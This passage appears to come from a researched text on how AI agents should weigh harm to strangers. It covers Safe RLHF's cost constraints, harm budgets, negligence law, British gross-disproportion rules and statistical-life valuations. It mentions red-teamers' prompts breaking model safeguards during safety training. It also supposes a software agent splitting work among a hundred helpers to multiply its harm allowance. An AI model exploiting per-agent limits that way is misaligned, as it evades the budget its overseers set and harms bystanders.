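*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this method to chatbots. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. Harm includes helping a user hurt someone else, such as by answering a question about how to become a serial killer.

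The researchers first defined a limit on harm that every answer had to meet. This was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average harm instead and adjusted the multiplier during training. Over three rounds, harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier wasn't the only cause of this drop, because human testers also supplied new prompts that had broken the model's safeguards.

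They also tried fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost. The lowest two and the highest three improved one objective at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjustable multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4.

A limit on average harm lets very safe answers make up for dangerous ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) tries to correct this problem, called safety compensation. Training under an average limit also doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the model to meet it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and harm while the model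 writes.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for going back to a fixed penalty, but one that applies only to harm above the limit:

$$
\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; H(\pi) - d\big).
$$

With this penalty, any $\lambda$ above the shadow price of 0.4 makes the delivery robot choose the 40:60 mix. At $\lambda = 1$ the robot uses its budget exactly, whereas with an ordinary coefficient of 1 it always takes the detour. The penalty matches the game against an opponent who can't raise the multiplier above a ceiling. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a game is equivalent to a harm limit as long as the permitted multipliers include the right one and some policy does strictly less harm than the limit.

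Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least the largest possible reward divided by $\varepsilon$. In practice they chose a moderate $\lambda$ by trying several values, so this guarantee doesn't apply to the models they trained, and the method still requires some tuning. The penalty also covers only average harm.

In 1,172 comparisons with Safe RLHF, human judges preferred the answers from the paper's model 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. The cost model was also new, which may explain much of the gain. The old cost model had rated an answer unsafe because it told a novelist to call a locksmith. It rated 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model as safe. The new cost model rated 786 of them as safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those ratings.

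A budget for harm works only as well as harm is measured. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model that answers questions about images, with budgets of 10% for helping with harmful requests and 10% for refusing legitimate ones. Another model scored the answers and put the refusal rate at 18% when it was actually 2%. If a scorer overstates a rate by $b$, the multiplier pushes the true rate towards the budget minus $b$, which here was −6%. A refusal rate can't be negative, so the multiplier on refusals kept rising and worked against the harm budget.

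Han used a few hundred labelled answers to correct the scores that the multiplier used. Han also normalised each objective separately before applying the multiplier, because GRPO's usual rescaling would have cancelled it. The share of harmful answers to 1,037 unseen adversarial prompts fell from 8.9% with no budget to 4.8%, averaged over three training runs. Without the corrected scores, the budget reduced the share only to 7.6%. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests gave 5.0%, but the model then refused a quarter of a set of legitimate requests.

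With a more accurate scorer, Han compared budgets with fixed weights, using one training run for each.

| Setting | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No budget | 12.2% |
| Budget of 20% | 12.0% |
| Budget of 10% | 7.6% |
| Budget of 5% | 6.5% |
| Fixed weight of 2 | 8.1% |
| Fixed weight of 1.42 | 12.0% |

Under the 10% budget, the multiplier peaked at 2 and ended at 1.42. A fixed weight of 2 worked about as well as the budget, but a fixed weight of 1.42 achieved almost nothing. An engineer couldn't have known this without running the budget first. Training stopped after 80 steps without meeting the tightest budget, and in one of three repeated runs the 10% budget barely helped. When Han set the scorer to underestimate harm, the multiplier fell to zero and the rate went back to 12.2%.

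### A thousand separate budgets

Suppose a thousand delivery robots each make one trip a day, and all keep to their 3-minute limit. Pedestrians may still lose 3,000 minutes a day in total. Nobody chose that total, and it doubles if the fleet doubles. The losses may also fall on a small group. If a hundred stallholders bear all the harm done in the market, each of them loses 24 minutes a day when robots make 400 trips a day through it.

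This gets worse if all the robots run the same update from the same starting value, because their multipliers then move together and all thousand drive through the market on the same two trips out of every five. Each robot estimated 6 minutes of harm as if it were the only robot there, so the true figure is likely to be higher. Starting the multipliers at different values would spread the robots out.

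Giving each agent its own budget also rewards splitting the work. Two robots that carry a parcel in relay get a combined budget of 6 minutes instead of 3, and a software agent that hands subtasks to a hundred helpers could multiply the harm it is allowed by a hundred unless the helpers share its budget.

The firm can instead set one limit on harm for the whole fleet. Suppose 500 robots work in the first town, where the shadow price is 0.4, and 500 in the second, where it is 1.6. With separate limits, they save customers 7,000 minutes a day. With a shared limit of 3,000 minutes of harm, the first town's robots always take the detour and the second town's take the shortcut on 80% of trips. Customers then save 8,200 minutes for the same total harm. The shadow price is now 1.6 for every robot, so the shared limit works as a single caring coefficient that adjusts automatically.

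The improvement harms pedestrians in the second town, who lose 2,500 minutes a day instead of 1,500, while those in the first town lose only 500. The firm could prevent this with a separate cap for each market, but each cap would need its own multiplier. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, shared limits are one reason safe learning is harder for groups of agents, and research on such groups is at an early stage. When several firms' robots use the same market, no firm can keep the total within a cap on its own, so somebody has to divide the allowance among them.

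## How does negligence law weigh precautions against harm to strangers?

Somebody has to decide how much business a firm should give up to keep strangers safe, whether the firm uses a coefficient or a harm budget. Courts make such decisions when an injured person sues. Under the law of *negligence*, people who injure others by failing to take reasonable care must pay compensation. The best-known American test of reasonable care works like a caring coefficient of 1, but jurors often judge care in other ways, and British safety law requires more than the American test.

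### The sinking of the *Anna C*

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug readjusted its mooring lines so that the tug could fetch another barge. Soon afterwards the *Anna C* broke loose with five other barges and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant, or bargee, had left 21 hours earlier. The barge tipped over, dumped the flour and sank.

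The question in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) was whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability $P$ that the barge will break away, the gravity $L$ of the injury if she does, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

$$
B < P L .
$$

This is the *Hand formula*. Hand put no numbers into it. He pointed out that the harbour was crowded and busy with war traffic, which raised the risk, and that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", which added to the burden. The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had an excuse. It left open whether a bargee must stay aboard at night, a question it thought custom might settle.

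The owner recovered all its losses from the collision, which a bargee couldn't have prevented, but only two-thirds of its losses from the sinking. The formula therefore reduced what a victim could claim. A caring coefficient makes no such reduction, because it gives a pedestrian's loss the same weight whether or not she could easily have stepped aside.

### Applying the formula to the delivery robot

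The formula as Hand wrote it compares a precaution with doing nothing. When several precautions are available, the useful comparison is between the extra cost of each step and the extra harm it prevents:

| Step | Extra cost to the customer | Harm spared | Is skipping it negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour instead of shortcut | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | yes |
| Giving up instead of detour | 8 minutes | 1 minute | no |

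(A real court would rarely compensate anyone for a lost minute, so the minutes here stand in for injuries.)

Each step needs to be compared with the next best option. Suppose the parcel is less urgent, so that the shortcut saves the customer 5.5 minutes and the detour saves 3.5. The detour spares 5 of the 6 minutes that giving up would spare. Giving up would take another 3.5 minutes from the customer to spare the last one, so the firm may send the robot by the detour. If giving up were compared only with the shortcut, the formula would seem to require it, because the customer would lose 5.5 minutes to spare 6.

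Precautions can also work together. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, imagines a railway whose engines set fire to crops. Spark arresters cost $50,000 a year and prevent $40,000 of expected damage, and a water tank costs $15,000 and prevents $12,500. Neither is worth its cost alone. Together they cost $65,000 and prevent $89,500, so a railway that adopts neither is negligent. An agent would miss this if it considered each precaution separately instead of comparing whole plans.

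The robot's switching rule has the same form. It takes the safer option when the task reward lost is less than the harm avoided multiplied by a coefficient $w$. With $w = 1$ and both sides in the same unit, this is the Hand formula. The law sets only a minimum, so the formula supports a coefficient of at least 1. A robot with a coefficient of 3 takes every precaution the formula requires and some it doesn't, and extra care is not negligence. Taking the detour once wouldn't prove that the robot's coefficient is at least 1, since a coefficient of 0.5 leads to the same choice.

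The match also depends on whose burden counts. Pandya defines $B$ as the cost to the defendant, including lost profit. If a railway would lose $210,000 in ticket sales because steam enthusiasts dislike electric trains, that loss counts against electrifying the line. Under this definition, the customer's 2 minutes would count only to the extent that they cost the firm money, whereas a robot's task reward can include the customer's time in full.

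### How judges and jurors decide

Judges don't typically tell juries about the formula, according to Pandya, and courts accept other arguments about what care was reasonable. Hand warned in 1949 that the formula's quantities are hard to estimate. Some defendants, such as railways and bus companies, face a stricter standard and may have to take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. This implies a coefficient above 1, though the standard traditionally protects passengers rather than bystanders.

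Custom is the main alternative to the formula. In a 1932 case about tugs without radios, Hand wrote that common precautions are usually reasonable but never strictly define what is reasonable, so a whole industry can be negligent. Ordinary people seem to give custom more weight than Hand did. In a 2021 study by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger, 99 people read about four accidents and judged whether someone was negligent for omitting a precaution. The scenarios varied in how common the precaution was and whether it was cheap or expensive.

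Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the study with seven language models. Each model answered as 99 invented people with different ages, incomes and politics. Each question had its own session, so a model could not adjust an answer to fit its earlier ones. The table shows how far each change moved the average judgement on a 21-point negligence scale.

| Change in the scenario | People | Models as invented people | Models as ordinary assistants |
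|---|---|---|---|
| 90% take the precaution, instead of 10% | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| The precaution is cheap, instead of expensive | 1.1 | 4.41 | 6.75 |

All seven models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, like people, judged negligence more by what others do than by cost. The human study doesn't show that people ignore cost, because it was small and its data would also fit an effect of 2.5 points. The relative sizes of the two effects also depend on how far apart the scenarios set the costs. Arbel suggests that the models may give cost more weight than people do because they were trained on legal texts that say it should matter.

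This is a reason not to replace a coefficient with an instruction to "act reasonably". If nine in ten delivery robots drove through the market, a model that judged care mainly by custom could rate the shortcut as acceptable, even though the shoppers would be no safer.

### When cost must be grossly disproportionate

Other critics, including the American legal scholars Mark Geistfeld and Gregory Keating, accept that courts should weigh safety against cost but argue that safety should count for more than money. A broken spine can end someone's plans for her life, which a somewhat lower profit doesn't do. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, cites Keating and a co-author for the point that the law has long given bodily injury special weight against commercial interests. That supports a coefficient above 1 on harm to bystanders but doesn't determine how far above 1 it should be.

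British safety law comes closer to setting a numerical weight. It requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death. In the passage quoted in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit GPG January 2019 Edition 1* (2019), a guide for pipeline operators, the court weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may leave out a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", and so loses if the evidence is unclear.

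Britain's workplace safety regulator is the Health and Safety Executive, or HSE. Its guidance gives rules of thumb for how many times larger than the benefit a cost may be before it becomes grossly disproportionate. They go back to its evidence to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Each factor plays the role of a caring coefficient, once a separate money value for preventing a death has put both sides in pounds. Applied to the delivery example, they give:

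| Who is at risk | Factor | Must the robot take the detour? | Must it give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, low risk | 2 | yes | no |
| Workers | up to 3 | yes | no |
| Public, high risk | 10 | yes | yes |

The last row illustrates the arithmetic. Nuclear inspectors chose a factor of 10 for a different kind of danger than bumps in a market.

Because the factor rises with the risk, no fixed coefficient can reproduce the rule. An agent that followed the rule would weight the same expected injury five times as heavily for a person already at high risk as for one at low risk. The fixed threshold that some philosophers propose for rights works the other way. HSE has no algorithm for gross disproportion, however, and judges each case separately. It also says that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument for leaving out a precaution and can't undermine established good practice.

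The test has critics in Britain too. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a judgment in *Baker v Quantum* that called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute's words. In 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed asking only what is proportionate. The UK government replied in March 2026 that it would define the term in law for the nuclear industry by the end of the year, without reducing protection.

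Its complaint is that precautions have gone beyond the point where they benefit health. One regulatory target for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites is 0.02 millisieverts, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 a year from all sources. If the complaint is right, part of the problem is in the estimates of harm, and a lower factor would only partly correct that. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late by late September.

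### Strict liability and the duty to rescue

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Suppose the delivery robot's firm can charge customers for all the time it saves them. Under negligence, the firm earns 10 minutes' worth from the shortcut and pays 6 in damages, while it earns 8 from the detour and pays nothing, because taking the detour is reasonable. Under strict liability, it would also pay 1 for the detour's harm. The firm chooses the detour under either rule, but under negligence the pedestrians bear the detour's one minute of harm themselves.

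The rules differ more over whether to make the trip at all. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that courts judge how carefully people do something but seldom how often they do it. Suppose a trip by the detour saves the customer only half a minute and still delays pedestrians by one minute. A firm that must pay for that minute would cancel the trip. Under negligence, as courts usually apply it, the firm can keep sending the robot. It then gives bystanders a weight of 1 when choosing the route but zero when deciding how many trips to make.

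Suppose the same trip also keeps a van off the road, which saves other drivers 3 minutes. The trip is now worth making, for a total gain of 2.5 minutes, but the firm can't charge those drivers, so strict liability would still lead it to cancel. Benefits of this kind are central to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), which defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers of large, general-purpose AI models. These developers may also create large benefits that they can't charge for, and Ramakrishnan argues that negligence takes better account of them. The argument applies only where those benefits are real, and developers have an incentive to exaggerate them.

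Neither rule normally makes people liable for failing to help. In American and English law, a person who sees someone drowning usually has no duty to rescue her unless he caused the danger, began a rescue or has a special relationship with her, such as a parent's with a child. A few American states and many European countries do require easy rescues. A standard summary of American law ties the ordinary duty of care to conduct that "creates a risk of physical harm". A robot that rolls towards a pedestrian must therefore brake, but a parked robot usually needn't warn her of an approaching cyclist. In terms of separate weights on harm and help, the law puts about 1 on harm and zero on help.

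The usual reason for this gap is liberty, since a general duty to help could take over a person's life, but that reason is weaker for a robot. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that current AI programs have neither individual autonomy nor political liberty to protect. They use this to argue that a program's lack of bad intention shouldn't excuse the harm it causes, and they don't discuss rescue. But sounding a horn doesn't restrict the robot's freedom or delay its customer. A principal could still object to a duty that made the robot abandon deliveries to look for people in need, so the argument supports giving help a small weight better than it supports giving it an equal one.

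### A standard of care for AI

A program can't be sued because the law treats AI as property, which has no duties of its own, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*. Ayres and Balkin therefore propose to measure an AI agent's behaviour against an outside standard, such as reasonable care, and to hold the people and firms behind it responsible. A court then doesn't need to determine what the agent intended. A firm also shouldn't owe less care because it replaced a human courier with a machine. If the job requires more than ordinary care, as managing a client's money does, the firm owes that higher standard whether a person or a machine does the work.

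What counts as reasonable for a machine is less clear. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks comparing AI with people would set too low a bar, since AI should outperform them at many tasks. He also thinks there are often too few similar systems to compare it with other AI. He would call an AI negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all people and machines doing the same activity.

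Suppose human couriers injure 10 people per million deliveries and robots injure an average of 2. If humans make 90% of deliveries, the combined rate is 9.2, and a firm whose robots injure 8 passes. Once robots make 90% of deliveries, the combined rate falls to 2.8 and the same firm fails.

The standard's main attraction is that it tightens as machines improve, but it doesn't account for the cost of precautions. A firm with an injury rate of 2.7 could pass without adding a one-dollar bumper that would halve its injuries, while a firm at 2.9 could fail even if any improvement would be ruinously expensive. An injury rate also counts a bruise and a death equally. The proposal resembles a harm budget that a firm's competitors set, and like any harm budget, it implies different trade-offs between cost and harm for different firms.

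Abungu addresses $P$, the probability of harm in Hand's formula. A defendant is liable in negligence only for foreseeable harm, and a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular chain of events. In one of Abungu's examples, a home-control agent turns on a stove at night and starts a fire. He answers that much of this unpredictability comes from developers' own "abstraction choices", such as preferring performance to a system that people can interpret. He would have courts consider broad categories of risk when they decide whether a developer owed a duty at all. It is foreseeable that an autonomous agent may injure someone through malfunction, misuse or misaligned goals, even if the stove fire itself was not. Whether the developer was careless, and whether the carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury, would still depend on the details, so the proposal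 does not amount to strict liability.

The burden $B$ can be just as hard to determine. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a hospital whose AI detects tumours from patterns that doctors can't see. Doctors can't check each result, so the burden of requiring them to do so is in effect infinite, and the hospital isn't negligent under the formula. Htin would give $B$ a definite meaning by requiring firms to design workable human oversight and follow recognised safety standards. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume its developer negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed such a standard. However, a firm might then complete the paperwork but leave out a cheap precaution that the standard doesn't mention.

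Ramakrishnan would also let juries hear some cases in which the victim can't identify the faulty precaution. The victim would need no further proof of carelessness if the model did something that would be close to a crime or deliberate wrong in a person, or if it clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect. But Ramakrishnan doesn't think liability is enough, because the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating new dangers and so creating evidence for future plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulation before release, with government bodies or independent experts checking that developers investigate and reduce risks.

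### The firm's duty and the agent's rule

All these standards apply to people and firms. A firm's duty to weigh harm equally doesn't imply that it should build a robot with a coefficient of 1 on harm to bystanders.

Suppose the robot's sensors miss so many people that it estimates every harm at a third of its true size. It estimates the harm to pedestrians at 2 minutes instead of 6 for the shortcut, and at 20 seconds instead of a minute for the detour. With a coefficient of 1, it scores the shortcut at 8 and the detour at about 7.7, so it drives through the market. A court that knew the true figures would find that the firm had failed to take a worthwhile precaution. The firm could buy better sensors, or it could raise the coefficient to 3, which cancels the error and sends the robot along the detour. The Hand formula also applies to raising the coefficient, since this is a precaution whose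 burden is slower deliveries and whose benefit is fewer injuries.

A firm can also meet its duty with a robot that gives bystanders very little weight. Suppose a separate speed limiter holds the robot to walking pace in crowds, so that the shortcut saves the customer 9 minutes and delays pedestrians by only half a minute. Even a robot with a coefficient of 0.1 then takes a route that the formula accepts, because the detour would be slower and do more harm. The firm has taken care by fitting the speed limiter, but if the limiter failed, the low coefficient would leave pedestrians with little protection.

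The coefficient could still matter in court. Mukherjee and Chang propose that judges treat an AI's safety features as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. An injured pedestrian's lawyer could then use a log showing that an engineer lowered the coefficient from 3 to 0.1 to speed up deliveries, or test results showing that the firm knew its sensors missed people.

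## What exchange rates between money and lives do governments use?

The factors that British regulators use for gross disproportion multiply a money value for preventing a death. Governments usually express that value as the *value of a statistical life*, or VSL, which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay \$142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Without the payment, one of them would die on average, so the group is paying

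$$
\text{VSL} = 100{,}000 \times \$142 = \$14.2 \text{ million}
$$

to prevent one expected death. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose it is. The figure doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

The US Department of Transportation also values a statistical life at \$14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026).

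### Where the number comes from

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life at the victim's expected earnings. Economists have since based the value on what people give up for safety, which they measure in two main ways.

One way to estimate the rate is to compare wages. If two jobs are otherwise alike, but one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays \$1,420 more a year, the workers who take it accept a rate of \$14.2 million per death. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists have to separate the pay for danger from the pay for everything else, and they must assume that workers know the risks.

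The other method is to ask people in surveys how much they would pay to reduce a risk. Researchers can describe the risk exactly, but the choices are hypothetical, and people often don't offer twice as much to remove twice the risk. When they don't, the VSL depends on the size of the risk the researcher asked about.

*A two-stage random-effects estimator* (Newbold, Dockins and colleagues, 2025) lists a dozen earlier syntheses, with estimates of the value of a statistical life from \$0.2 million to \$14.4 million in 2020 dollars. The lowest come from surveys, after a correction for selective publication by journals. In the paper's own American data, studies of real choices average about \$8.5 million and surveys about \$7.2 million. Newbold and colleagues suggest a central figure of about \$8 million and a range of \$6 million to \$10 million.

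The transport department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* lists 15 wage studies and averages nine that the department selected, which gives \$9.14 million in 2012 dollars. The department left out two studies because their estimates, \$21.65 million and \$36.17 million, seemed implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about \$12.7 million.

It brings the figure up to date with the formula

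$$
\text{VSL}_T = \text{VSL}_0 \times \frac{P_T}{P_0} \times \left(\frac{I_T}{I_0}\right)^{\varepsilon},
$$

where $P$ is the price level, $I$ is real income and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the VSL grows when income grows by 1%. The department used 0.55 for $\varepsilon$ until 2013 and has used 1 since, a compromise between studies that disagree.

| Base year | VSL |
|---|---|
| 2007 | \$5.8 million |
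| 2012 | \$9.1 million |
| 2015 | \$9.6 million |
| 2020 | \$11.6 million |
| 2025 | \$14.2 million |

Most of the jump between 2007 and 2012 came from the new choice of studies.

### The price of a trip

If a route carries a 1 in 10 million risk of killing a pedestrian, the expected cost is

$$
\frac{\$14.2 \text{ million}}{10 \text{ million}} = \$1.42 .
$$

*Demand Modeling for Advanced Air Mobility* (2024) prices the risk of a trip in the same way, multiplying a VSL by a fatality rate. Injuries can go into the sum too, because the transport department values them as fractions of a death:

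| Worst injury | Fraction of VSL | Value at \$14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | \$42,600 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | \$667,400 |
| Serious | 0.105 | \$1.5 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | \$3.8 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | \$8.4 million |
| Unsurvivable | 1 | \$14.2 million |

Suppose the delivery robot's shortcut carries a 1 in 10 million risk of a death and a 1 in 100,000 risk of a minor injury. The risks cost \$1.42 and \$0.43, for a total of \$1.85. If the detour avoids both risks but takes 2 minutes longer, the robot also needs a price for the customer's time. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), which applies risk analysis to automated vehicles, cites a 2015 transport department value of \$13.30 an hour. At that rate the delay costs 44 cents, so the robot takes the detour. The customer's time would have to be worth more than \$55 an hour to justify the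 shortcut.

If task reward and harm to bystanders are both measured in dollars, this robot has a caring coefficient of 1. A gross-disproportion factor of 2 or 10 would raise the coefficient to 2 or 10. If the designers instead measure task reward in minutes of customers' time, one death has to count for about 64 million minutes, or 122 years.

Putting a price on the risk of each trip also accounts for tiny risks that a cutoff would ignore. If ten thousand robots each make ten trips a day, charges of \$1.42 per trip add up to about \$52 million a year, the price of three or four deaths.

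The idea is already familiar to vehicle makers. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* cites a 2015 Google patent on how a self-driving car could take risks into account. Newbold and colleagues mention the collision-avoidance settings of driverless cars as one use for better VSL estimates.

### What a common rate settles

A single rate is most useful for making decisions consistent. Suppose the robot's makers spend \$2 million a year on cameras that prevent 0.02 deaths a year, and reject a \$50,000 speed limiter that would prevent 0.05. They are paying \$100 million per death prevented by the cameras while refusing to pay \$1 million per death prevented by the limiter. At a VSL of \$14.2 million, they would buy the limiter and drop the cameras, which would save \$1.95 million and prevent more deaths. They don't need a precise VSL, since any figure between \$1 million and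 \$100 million leads to the same decision.

The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* warns that when policymakers don't state an exchange rate between money and lives, the rates their decisions imply can differ greatly from case to case.

AI agents without a stated rate are likely to have the same problem. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six language models between 10 cents and 1,000 euros to accept various discomforts, and defined each model's price as the sum it accepted half the time. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek models consistently accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o required much more money for the same discomforts. A firm that switched models could change its exchange rate without anyone deciding to.

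### Consent, large risks and missing markets

A worker who takes the dangerous job gets the extra \$1,420, but a pedestrian gets none of the \$1.42, which the robot only subtracts from a score. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that is critical of how regulators use the VSL, objects that analysts apply the risk preferences of workers and survey respondents to everyone. The objection is stronger for bystanders, because the evidence concerns risks that people chose or would pay to reduce. If a pedestrian has a right not to be endangered, the better measure is how much she would have to be paid to accept the danger, and people usually demand more to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it. The VSL is therefore more convincing as a minimum price for endangering her than as a justification for doing so.

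The rate also stops working when the risk to one person is large. Suppose the robot's cameras show a woman lying in its path, and driving on has an even chance of killing her. The calculation puts the expected cost at \$7.1 million, so a robot whose \$10 million cargo would spoil if it stopped should drive on. The evidence does not support that conclusion. The OECD defines the VSL as the value of avoiding the death of an *unidentified* person, and the transport department warns that a constant VSL is not appropriate once the payment is a substantial part of someone's annual income. Few people could pay \$7.1 million to escape a one-in-two chance of death, and few would accept any sum to face it. Designers need a separate rule for these cases, such as a limit on the risk to any one person.

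The economist Charles Jones meets the same difficulty when he applies the value of a life to AI policy. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that at \$10 million per life, removing a 1% risk that AI kills everyone would be worth \$100,000 per person. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about \$85,000. In a simplified version of his model, the recommended spending is 40% of national output every year for ten years. That version treats a dollar as equally valuable however much people have already given up. When Jones drops this and one other approximation, the figure falls to 15.8%.

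The answer also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that half the risk is avoidable and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the avoidable part, which is a guess. Without counting future generations, he finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the scenarios he tries. Spending nothing is best in some scenarios where the risk is low and the money achieves little.

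Other harms have no market from which to infer a price. Even for physical injuries, the transport department couldn't find estimates of what people would pay to avoid each level of severity, so it used ratings of how much each injury reduces quality of life. Its injury scale doesn't cover a shopper's fright or her irritation at having to jump aside every morning, and a robot that counts only deaths and injuries gives these harms no weight.

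The OECD's average values of a statistical life are about \$1 million in low- and middle-income countries and between \$7.1 million and \$8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries, mainly because people with more money can pay more for safety. The OECD recommends using national values for national policies, though it accepts a common value across several countries in some situations. A robot that used local values would charge itself about 10 cents in a poorer country for a risk that costs \$1.42 in the United States. Within the United States, the transport department uses one value regardless of a person's income or age, even though its own sources report that richer workers pay more for safety.

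### A doubled value for children

Age has caused more open disputes. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission voted 3–2 to approve guidance that set the VSL for children at \$26 million, twice the adult figure, for testing how sensitive an analysis is to its assumptions (CPSC, 2024). *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) cites surveys of what people would pay to protect children, and society's spending on baby-proofing and safety caps. Commissioner Richard Trumka predicted in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children’s Lives* (2024) that the policy would "save countless kids from horrible deaths" and that other agencies would adopt it.

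They didn't, and the commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026. It gave four reasons in notice 2026-03655 in the Federal Register (2026):

- Other federal agencies use one value for all ages.
- The evidence came from only four survey studies, half of them outside the United States, and they concerned illnesses rather than dangerous products.
- The value would halve overnight on a child's 18th birthday.
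- Courts might strike down rules that relied on the new method, and the commission would appear to be inflating benefits to get the rules it wanted.

The evidence for doubling the value of a child's life is weak, especially since some of the measured differences between adults and children were not statistically significant. But that doesn't show that every death should be valued equally. If a child has 70 years left and an adult has 35, valuing their deaths equally makes each year of the child's life count half as much as each year of the adult's. Valuing years instead would lower the figure for old people. When the Environmental Protection Agency applied such a "senior discount" in 2003, there was a public outcry. Agencies have avoided the idea since, and they keep the uniform value partly because people object to every alternative.

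The commission added that it can still give children's safety priority when it decides which dangers to regulate. A delivery robot's designers can also protect children while valuing every pedestrian's life equally. Children are more likely to run into the road, so a robot that estimates this risk accurately will slow down near a school.

### When an agency stops counting

In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency announced, in its economic analysis of a rule for new gas turbines, that it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone (EPA, 2026). It argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", and that the effects of pollution become less certain as the air gets cleaner. It also criticised its practice of valuing every ton of pollution at a national average, since a ton released near a city harms more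 people than one released in a desert. The agency will keep estimating emissions in tons, and says it will return to money values once it trusts its models.

EPA still counted the costs to industry in dollars, calculating that the rule would save firms between \$34 million and \$87 million over eight years at a 3% discount rate. The agency's 2024 proposal for stricter standards included an estimate of up to \$670 million in health benefits, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, but the final rule had no such figure.

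*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a reply from the research institute Resources for the Future, points out that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its central estimates for decades, and that scientific panels had repeatedly approved its methods. Its best argument is that EPA did not apply the same standard to costs, which are also uncertain. EPA's complaint about national averages is reasonable, but it supports using better local estimates or a wider range, not leaving out the dollar value.

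EPA's press secretary told NPR, in a report GBH carried, that the agency still considers health effects. In the same report, the law professor Richard Revesz responded that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore. The legal effect may be smaller than the headlines suggested. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) that Congress told EPA to set most air standards without weighing costs against the dollar value of health, so that comparison was never the legal basis for this rule.

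It can still shape policy, and the amounts at stake are large. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) estimates that finished and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power-plant standards will cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power-plant rollback alone, it values the lost health benefits at more than twice what EPA expects the change to save.

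An engineer who leaves a harm out of a robot's objective because it is hard to estimate makes the same mistake, since a missing term has a weight of zero. A rough range is more useful. If the risk of a death on the shortcut is between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 50 million, the expected cost is between \$7.10 and 28 cents. Counting deaths alone, the detour is worth its 44 cents of delay unless the risk is below about 1 in 32 million. That threshold falls within the range, so the engineer knows to improve the estimate of the risk.

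## How much do people care about strangers, and should AI agents match them?

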